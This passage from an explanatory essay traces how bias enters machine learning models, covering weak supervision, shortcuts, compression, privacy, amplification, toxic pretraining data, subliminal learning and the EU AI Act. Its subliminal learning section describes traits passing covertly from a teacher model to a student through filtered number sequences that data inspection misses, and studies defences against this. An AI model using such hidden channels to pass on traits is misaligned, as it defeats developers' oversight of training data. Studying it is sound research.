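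In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues tested base models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, and students almost always beat their supervisors. Across 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to their own size. Results were worst when the student was a reward model, which usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. This is a problem for preference training, because the language model can learn the reward model's mistakes.

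CSET's warning that a fine-tuned model will learn its labellers' common errors is therefore too strong, but the students did copy a good deal. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The same labels led to more or less copying depending on how long training lasted, which is the sort of result the design view predicts.

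Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is surprising because larger models have more capacity to memorise and training rewarded them for matching every label. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They also reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

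### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

The synthetic tests in the same paper suggest that even a strong model can copy the errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features that one GPT-4-family model computed for a set of science questions. The supervisor classifier used only some of the features and the student classifier used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

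They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to keep the error rate the same. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student copied the supervisor's mistakes but not the random flips, and finished about as accurate as the original supervisor. So the distinction from the hiring example also applies to features from a pretrained model.

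In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to every question as an opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" A student could then match its labels perfectly by repeating the opinion. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence term. The students were as capable as before, but their capability did not help once there was an easier way to fit the labels.

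This matters for social bias because a language model may find people's mistakes much easier to imitate than a small model's. Burns and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their set-up: their students had never trained on the output of weak models, while future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A small model's mistakes are often odd and have little to do with anything in the student's pretraining text, but the idea that women make worse engineers appears there many times. If labellers share that idea, the student already has what it needs to reproduce their mistakes, and the 20% or 50% recovery on language tasks could be far too optimistic. The experiments don't settle this, because they didn't use human labellers as weak supervisors.

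Later methods have closed more of the gap by choosing which weak labels to keep. In several settings in *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on filtered weak labels matched or beat students trained on correct labels, even though some of the labels kept were wrong. Part of the reason may be that the filter picked easier examples, which suited small students. It did favour lower-rated chess puzzles, but this could not explain the gains for larger students.

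### Learning from many people who err differently

The labels discussed so far came from one supervisor. Pretraining text comes from a huge number of people, and their mistakes can cancel out much as random label flips do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online games, and limited each model to games between players below a certain rating. The models had no access to the board or the rules, and nothing in the data indicated how good a player was. The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as its probability implies. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

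Suppose a model learns from three players and three positions, and each player blunders in one position and finds the best move in the other two. If they blunder in different positions, the best move gets two-thirds of the probability in every position. At a temperature of 1, the model is right two-thirds of the time, as often as each player. Near 0, it picks the most likely move, which is the one most of the players chose, so it is right every time. But if all three make the same blunder in the same position, the model will make it there too, at any temperature.

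Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the players contribute equally and the model learns their moves perfectly, it cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1. When the temperature was close to 0, however, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to make a blunder that decides the game.

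The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that weaker players' mistakes are more varied. A 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who also makes random blunders, but random blunders don't account for the gap between 1500 and 2000. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied than those in the other two sets. The researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames, and had only three datasets, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

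The same majority vote that removes one person's mistakes can strengthen a prejudice that most people share. If 70% of the sentences about nurses in the training text use "she", a model that has learned this proportion will write "she" about 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature near 0. Whether a large and varied group of writers averages out to something fair depends on whether they differ on the point in question. Writers differ a great deal in how they spell "accommodate", but probably much less in their assumptions about the sex of nurses.

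### What a student inherits and what it filters out

The experiments suggest that a student copies only the errors it can easily express. Theorists have since made this claim more precise, mostly for models simple enough to analyse.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which a crude rule supplies the labels for training a student model to tell positive texts from negative ones. The rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can match every label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and is useless on texts that contain neither word. A student built on a pretrained model of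 sentence meaning does better than the rule on the texts the rule covers, and reasonably well on the others.

The second student improves because texts with similar meanings lie close together in its representation. For example, the rule labels a review that begins "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive, but it labels nearby reviews like "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that treats similar texts alike would have to misclassify the second review to match the wrong label on the first. If most of the neighbours have correct labels, the student fits the data best by ignoring the mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that students correct their teachers under roughly these conditions.

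The rule's mistakes are systematic, since the same text always gets the same wrong label. So models can remove systematic errors as well as random ones, if the pattern is hard for them to fit. A prejudice against a group is usually easier to fit. If the student represents people from the same group as similar, the wrongly labelled applicants are close together in its representation, and it can fit their labels without making errors on other applicants.

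For linear students, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly how much error gets through. A linear student trains on fixed features and can represent some patterns and not others. Split the supervisor's error into the part the student can represent and the part it can't. For the basic kind of student they analyse, the result is

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

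where every term is an average squared error. The part it cannot represent disappears.

Two supervisors with the same average error can therefore produce students with very different errors. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen, for example, if the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the supervisor's.

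Developers can't tell which case they are in from the supervisors' labels alone, however many they have. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to a developer without correct labels but have opposite best choices of supervisor. A modest number of correct labels is enough to decide. A company that uses old hiring decisions as labels therefore has reason to pay someone to check a sample carefully, which is more useful than knowing that the labels are 90% accurate. The exact results assume that the student's predictions depend linearly on its labels, which is not true when developers fine-tune a whole language model, so the formula is best treated as a guide to the mechanism.

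Another result suggests that a student doesn't have to know more than its teacher to outperform it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses random-feature networks that differ only in width, so neither has any knowledge from pretraining. In favourable conditions, the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets, or if training stops at the wrong time, the student gains less or nothing. Burns and colleagues attributed their results mainly to what strong models already know. That may well explain most of the gain in language models, but part of it could come from the student filtering out what it can't fit.

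### When one group is rare

When a teacher is worse on one group, the most common reason is that the group was rare in the teacher's training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens to the student in this case. Two shares matter here: the minority's share of the teacher's training data, and its share of the examples that the teacher labels for the student.

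In their theory, if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's data as of the student's, and there are enough examples, the student always outperforms its teacher. When the shares differ, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a difference of 20 percentage points reduces the gain about four times as much as a difference of 10. If the minority is 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, and the two groups are different enough, the student can fail to improve on its teacher at all, however many examples it gets.

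Liu and colleagues tested this with pretrained image models on four datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 5% of the pictures break the pattern. In BFFHQ, a set of faces, nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men, and only 0.5% of the pictures are exceptions. When the teacher's data was balanced, adding minority examples to the student's data helped, as most people would expect. When the teacher had learned from the original lopsided data, the student's gain over its teacher shrank as the student's own data became more balanced, both in average accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-off group.

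A plausible reason is that the teacher often mislabels minority examples, so adding more of them also adds more wrong labels. LeCun's remedy of balancing the categories relies on correct labels. If a biased model supplies the labels, balancing only the student's data can lose much of the benefit, so the developer also needs to fix the teacher.

Liu and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't require group labels. After the first round of training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Relative to ordinary training, it raised accuracy on the worst-off group by about 21% on average on Waterbirds, but by only about 4% on the faces. However, when the teacher's data was imbalanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority,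 so the fix discarded most of the minority examples that balancing had added.

Their analysis of fairness is a little more encouraging. A biased teacher can still produce a student whose errors are equal across the two groups, if the student's data is balanced and the student represents group differences very differently from its teacher. If they represent the groups similarly, the student inherits the teacher's bias. Language models that learned from much the same web text are probably closer to the second case. Even when the student's errors are equal across groups, a biased teacher can make it less accurate for everybody.

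### Shortcuts: wrong lessons from correct labels

A model can also make errors even when every label is correct. This happens when the training data contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that data but isn't what the label is meant to track.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell code from prose. All the code examples contained Spanish text and all the prose examples were in English, so the labels fitted sorting by language just as well as sorting code from prose. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language, even though it had surely learned the difference between code and prose in pretraining.

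The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs of features and found they could give each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two features' scores predicted which one a fine-tuned model would follow in about 92% of pairs. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, which is worrying for anyone training a model to detect them. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to use helped in most cases. Adding examples that broke the pattern, such as English code, also helped in most cases, but often failed for features like lying. An AI system did most of the work, and the researchers estimate that their overall explanation has about an 80% chance of being correct.

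Some researchers think the problem comes from how classifiers learn, and that generative models could avoid it. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, P(label | input). A generative classifier learns the probability of an input given a label, P(input | label), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label. To detect toxic comments, for example, a developer trains a language model to write comments that follow a "toxic" or "not toxic" marker. The developer then classifies a new comment by checking which marker makes its words more likely.

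Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that an ordinary classifier can fit most of its examples with the shortcut alone. Once it does so confidently, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so training does little to move it towards the intended feature, and it memorises the exceptions. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it can't rely on the shortcut alone. Li and colleagues tested both kinds on five standard benchmarks, training every model from scratch so that pretraining could not explain the difference. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-off group was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for the ordinary one. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and mentions of religion, race or sexuality can act as shortcuts, the figures were 61.4% and 53.3%. The generative classifier's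 average accuracy on that dataset was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for the ordinary one.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, find the opposite for text. They rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones sounded like Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones sounded like Shakespeare, then tested the models on reviews with randomly assigned styles. The worst-off group consisted of reviews whose style clashed with their sentiment. The generative classifier, based on GPT-2, got almost none of these right, while BERT, an ordinary classifier, got about 27% right. BERT also did better on the worst-off group in CivilComments at every model size.

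Both papers start from the fact that a generative classifier has to model everything in the input. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it learn the intended feature, while Kasa and colleagues argue that it makes the classifier learn the shortcut as well, so that it rates a positive review in Shakespearean English as very unlikely to be positive. With unlimited data and perfect training, generative and discriminative classifiers would give identical answers, because Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other. Both would treat Shakespearean style as nine-to-one evidence of a negative review, which clear enough praise would outweigh. The papers therefore disagree about the mistakes that imperfect models make, and there is no reason to expect these to be the same for photographs of birds and for film reviews.

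Kasa and colleagues made the better-controlled comparison. In an artificial task, they matched the two kinds of model almost exactly in size and training, and the generative one still relied more on the shortcut. Li and colleagues compared very different architectures in their image tests, but they also analysed a simple artificial task and found that either kind can do better, depending on how strong the shortcut is and how much irrelevant variation the inputs contain. The two papers' results on CivilComments are harder to reconcile. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues chose among their models by accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the more common class.

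Kasa and colleagues also tried models that train on the text first and the label after it, and then predict the label as the next token. These often did much better on the worst-off group than the pure generative classifiers, with 53% and 54% on CivilComments at the two larger sizes. This result gets less attention in this debate, but it may be the most useful one for large language models, because people normally classify with them in the same way, by giving the model the text and asking for the label. Putting the label last doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts, though, since the model that confused code with Spanish also worked this way.

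## Does bias enter only through the data?

People who say that bias comes from data may mean only that a model needs some pattern in its data, such as a shortage of one group or a common stereotype, to become biased. Others make the stronger claim that the data determine how biased the model will be, so a developer can solve the problem by reading and cleaning the data carefully enough.

LeCun's thought experiment about photos from Senegal supports the weak claim, and little of the later evidence counts against it. The strong claim is easier to refute because it predicts that models trained on the same data will be about equally biased, that cleaner data will produce a better-behaved model, and that someone who reads the data carefully will be able to foresee the problems. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and each fails in at least some cases.

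### The same data in a smaller network

Developers often compress a network so that it runs on a phone or costs less to use. Pruning removes some of its weights, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Neither changes the training data. Hooker argued in an essay that compression harms rare cases most, and the supporting experiments are in Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*.

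Researchers trained an image classifier to identify blond celebrities in photos. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men only 0.85%. The researchers then trained pruned versions on the same photos. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of non-blond men wrongly classified as blond rose by about 50%, compared with 6% for non-blond women.

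That comparison is the paper's main example, but the full results are less clear-cut. The error was rare before pruning, so a 50% rise took it from 0.9% to about 1.4% of non-blond men. The opposite error, missing someone who is blond, rose by 40% for women but only 8% for men, partly because the unpruned classifier already missed 63% of blond men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The gap by age is more convincing, since total errors rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. Pruning did change how errors were distributed across groups, but the rarer group's errors did not rise more on every measure.

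Later work also showed that the damage depends on how developers prune. According to *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased if developers prune across the whole network and then train it further. This qualifies Hooker's findings, but it doesn't support the strong claim that bias enters only through the data, because the difference came from how developers pruned and trained the networks on the same photos.

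For language models, quantization is the more common worry. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) reworks results from a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who asked models questions that the accompanying text didn't give enough information to answer. The correct answer was "unknown", and picking a person counted as bias. In selected results, which aren't typical, quantization raised the bias score by as much as 9.4 points on questions about age in one benchmark and 14.2 points on questions about Sikhs in another. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 benchmarks, warns that quantization may amplify or suppress social bias in unexpected ways. A developer therefore can't assume that compression leaves a model's fairness unchanged or makes it worse.

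### Private training and rare groups

Differential privacy limits how much any single person's record can affect a trained model. The usual method caps how much each example can contribute to a weight update, then adds random noise to the combined update.

Both changes can hurt a rare group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 990 common examples and 10 rare ones, the cap is 1, and the noise has a typical size of 10. The model already handles the common examples fairly well, so each pushes with a strength of 1 and the cap doesn't affect them. It handles the rare ones badly, so each would push with a strength of 5, but the cap cuts this to 1. If the examples in each group all push the same way, the cap reduces the rare group's total from 50 to 10, which is no bigger than the noise. The common group's total stays at 990, so the noise hardly affects it.

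*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found this pattern in several kinds of model. Private training reduced the accuracy of face classifiers more on darker-skinned faces, and that of tweet sentiment classifiers more on African-American English. In a test with language models, accuracy fell most for people with bigger vocabularies, who are not a disadvantaged group in the usual sense but use rarer words.

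In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the well-represented classes and by 68 on the rare one. But on two sets of census records, the same paper found that the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. In one case men lost more, although the ordinary model was already less accurate for women. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), helps to explain the exceptions. It traces the gap in accuracy loss to how rare a group is, how strongly the cap affects its examples, and how large its distinguishing features are, so counting the people in each group measures only one of the three causes.

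These results are consistent with the weak claim, since the bias usually starts with a group that is rare in the data. But even a developer who had examined the tweets perfectly would also need to know the privacy settings to tell how the finished model would handle African-American English.

### When the output is more skewed than the data

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. The hiring classifier in the previous section did this by always choosing the more likely label.

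The best-known measurements come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied models that name the activity in a photo and the person doing it. In the training photos of cooking, 67% of the cooks were women, but the model labelled 84% of the cooks in new photos as women. We would expect this from a model that falls back on the more likely answer when a picture is unclear. Without changing the data, Zhao and colleagues then required the model's predictions, taken as a whole, to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This removed between 40% and 48% of the amplification on two tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

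Amplification is harder to measure in image generators because people can compare the output with the wrong part of the training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the share in its training images. At first the model seemed to amplify the imbalance a lot. But the training captions often mention gender and the prompts did not, so the two sets of images were not directly comparable.

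Suppose the training data contain 100 photos of engineers, 40 of them women. Thirty of the photos of women have the caption "female engineer", and all the other photos have the caption "engineer". Of the 70 photos with the plain caption, 10 show women, or about 14%. A model that has learned the link between captions and photos perfectly will therefore draw a woman about 14% of the time when someone asks for "an engineer". Compared with the 40% in the data as a whole, that looks like severe amplification, but the model has only reproduced the pattern in the captions.

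When Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more comparable, most of the apparent amplification disappeared. This partly supports the view that bias comes from the data, since the model's output matched its data more closely than it had seemed to. But it also shows how easily inspecting the data can mislead, because someone who counted the women among the engineers would have found 40% and wrongly expected roughly that from the model.

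### Toxic text that made a model easier to detoxify

If bad behaviour comes from bad data, removing the bad data should help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text. They pretrained small language models, each with about a billion parameters, on a cleaned web dataset mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the 4chan share of the mix from 0% to 25% by adding posts.

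The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was *steering*, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. An automated rater scored the output from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. These are the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
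|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was worse than the model trained without it, as we would expect if bias entered only through the data. It was better after every treatment, and much better after preference training or steering.

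Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap. If toxic text is rare, training does little to separate toxicity from other concepts, and an attempt to suppress it also disturbs whatever it overlaps with. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from internal activity more accurately when the training text had included 4chan.

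With steering, toxicity was lowest when 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. The strong steering that produced the 2.6 in the table also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had very little effect on this. The models were tiny by current standards and learned from at most 26 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. Low toxicity also doesn't rule out stereotyping, since a polite reference letter can still describe women as less brilliant.

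Still, the result fits with other work on filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, and the resulting models lacked that knowledge even after attempts to train it back in. The paper notes that filtering has worked much less well against toxicity. One suggested reason is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, but can avoid making a pathogen without understanding how to make one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about AI systems behaving well improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly.

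If prejudice works like toxicity, sexism may be easier to train out of a model that has seen sexist arguments than out of one that has only learned to assume that engineers are men. This is a guess, but it is a reason to judge data filters by their effect on the finished model rather than by how much bad text they catch.

### Patterns that readers miss

The relevant pattern in the data is often much harder to spot than toxicity was in the 4chan experiment. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) asked two machine learning researchers to say whether passages came from C4 or FineWeb, two large web datasets made in similar ways. The researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small language model trained for the task was right 88% of the time. The differences also showed up in text generated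 by other models pretrained on such datasets. From that text, a classifier could tell which of three datasets each model had learned from with 89% accuracy.

These are statistical differences in format, vocabulary and topic, not prejudices, but they show that a model can learn and repeat a pattern that experts barely notice.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a more extreme case, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. Finally, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student never saw the instructions or the word "owl", yet when asked for its favourite animal, it said "owl" much more often than before.

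The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result for one small training step that helps to explain this, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar case. In a simplified version, both models start with the same weights, and the teacher has then shifted its weights by a small amount *d* to acquire its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on the number prompts for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One step of training with the squared loss moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

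*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a training step that imitates the teacher on any inputs, even random numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer. A student that starts from a different model has a different *J*, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the step could move the student in either direction. The guarantee covers only a single step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, and real fine-tuning takes thousands.

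A teacher that is only instructed to love owls has unchanged weights, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions act much like steering, shifting the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent "owl" by different directions, so a shift that accounts for one model's numbers does little to help another model predict them.

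A student often learns something less specific than its teacher's preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat 39% of the time, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that liked emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In about three-quarters of their tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. So even a company that knows its teacher model's traits exactly can't be sure what the student will learn.

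### Is subliminal learning an artifact?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The *rank* of the correction sets how many independent directions it can use. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 16,000.

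Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that subliminal learning was a side effect of LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the exact wording around the numbers. One student trained with the model's standard opening instructions in place mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers to questions about animals. With those instructions removed, the figure was 13%, not much above the original model's 9%. Blank and colleagues also failed to get the effect with full fine-tuning.

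Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, but Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with LoRA at rank 1. Full fine-tuning needed far more data, but it also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 sequences.

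Those sequences had to be different, because repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset if fine-tuning is free to change it a lot, but that acting like a cat lover is a simpler way to fit the data when the dataset is large or the student is tightly constrained. If so, two common precautions, collecting more data and limiting how far fine-tuning can change a model, can strengthen the hidden trait.

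I think the reply by Feng and colleagues shows that subliminal learning is not just a LoRA artifact. It does not answer the other half of Nief and colleagues' case, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same standard instructions they had used in training. They also reported results at the learning rate that passed on the trait most strongly in each setting, so their figures show what can happen rather than what usually happens.

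The 3% and 87% results matter more to the strong claim about data than the dispute over LoRA does. Both students learned from the same training numbers, so a developer could not have known which result to expect by inspecting those numbers.

More sophisticated inspection helps only somewhat. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, regardless of its apparent content. In one model, the best method identified the sequences behind a preference for dogs quite well, but did worse for elephants. In other models, removing whole sequences often made no clear difference. The most effective approach was to ignore the few numbers on which teachers with different traits would disagree, but this requires knowing enough about the hidden trait to build those other teachers.

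Changing the training data can be a better defence against subliminal learning than reading the data. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. Using a teacher from a different model family also helps, although Feng and colleagues still saw weak transfer between families. Other models wrote most of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning answers, so it was probably less exposed than a model that learns from its own earlier versions. Most of this research concerns favourite animals and colours, so it is only weak evidence about whether a prejudice could spread the same way.

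### Examining data under the EU AI Act

The weak claim still holds. Even the owl preference reached the student through its training data. But the fact that a bias came through the data doesn't mean that examining the data will reveal it, and some regulation assumes that it will.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the clearest example. It covers high-risk AI systems, including tools for screening job applicants. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying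 them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

These duties would catch a good deal of bias. Someone examining the hiring records in the first section would see that squares had lower ratings, and might ask why. Article 10 also allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which helps with the missing group labels that Hooker worried about. Other articles of the Act go beyond the data and require providers to test the finished system and manage its risks.

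A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's foundation model can examine its own fine-tuning examples, but usually not the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but it won't show how captions mention gender or which model wrote a set of answers. The company would learn more by asking which models produced any synthetic data and by comparing the tool's results for different groups of applicants. If it later quantizes the model to save money, it needs to repeat that comparison, even though the data haven't changed.

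## Does fine-tuning remove the biases of pretraining?

A company that adapts someone else's foundation model controls only the fine-tuning data, and researchers disagree about how much bias that data can remove. Some think the stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into the tasks it is fine-tuned for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Others think the fine-tuning data overwrites those stereotypes, so the company only has to make sure its own examples are unbiased.

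### Image models that kept old habits

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a very simple model to show how a bias can survive. The model scores an image with a weighted sum of its features, x. After each fine-tuning example, training changes the weights in proportion to

(prediction − label) × x

If a feature is missing from every fine-tuning image, its entry in x is always zero, so fine-tuning leaves its weight exactly as it was after pretraining.

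To test this in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and pretrained a classifier on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other sets of images that contained no squares. Adding a square to a new image still made the classifier more likely to misclassify it. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer, but it also appeared when they retrained every layer. They then added squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the squares were unrelated to the labels. This removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last one.

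More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. One classifier learned to tell dogs from cats using photos in which the dogs, but not the cats, always appeared with people. After fine-tuning on photos without people, it was still highly sensitive to whether a person was in the picture, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Another classifier learned to tell old faces from young ones using a dataset with too many old men and young women. It still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women. When only the last layer was retrained, this association remained even after fine-tuning on a dataset balanced by both age and sex.

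### Overwriting a bias on purpose

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They retrained every layer, mostly on small datasets, because people most need a pretrained model when they have little data. They pretrained one network to tell men from women so that it would start out strongly biased. They compared it with networks pretrained on other tasks, such as spotting hats, after fine-tuning each on 1,024 celebrity photos to detect one of 11 attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

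The gendered network ended up no more biased than the others on seven of the attributes, but more biased on the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes. The starting point mattered more when the attribute was closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, or when there were few examples. The starting point stopped making a difference at about 512 photos for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

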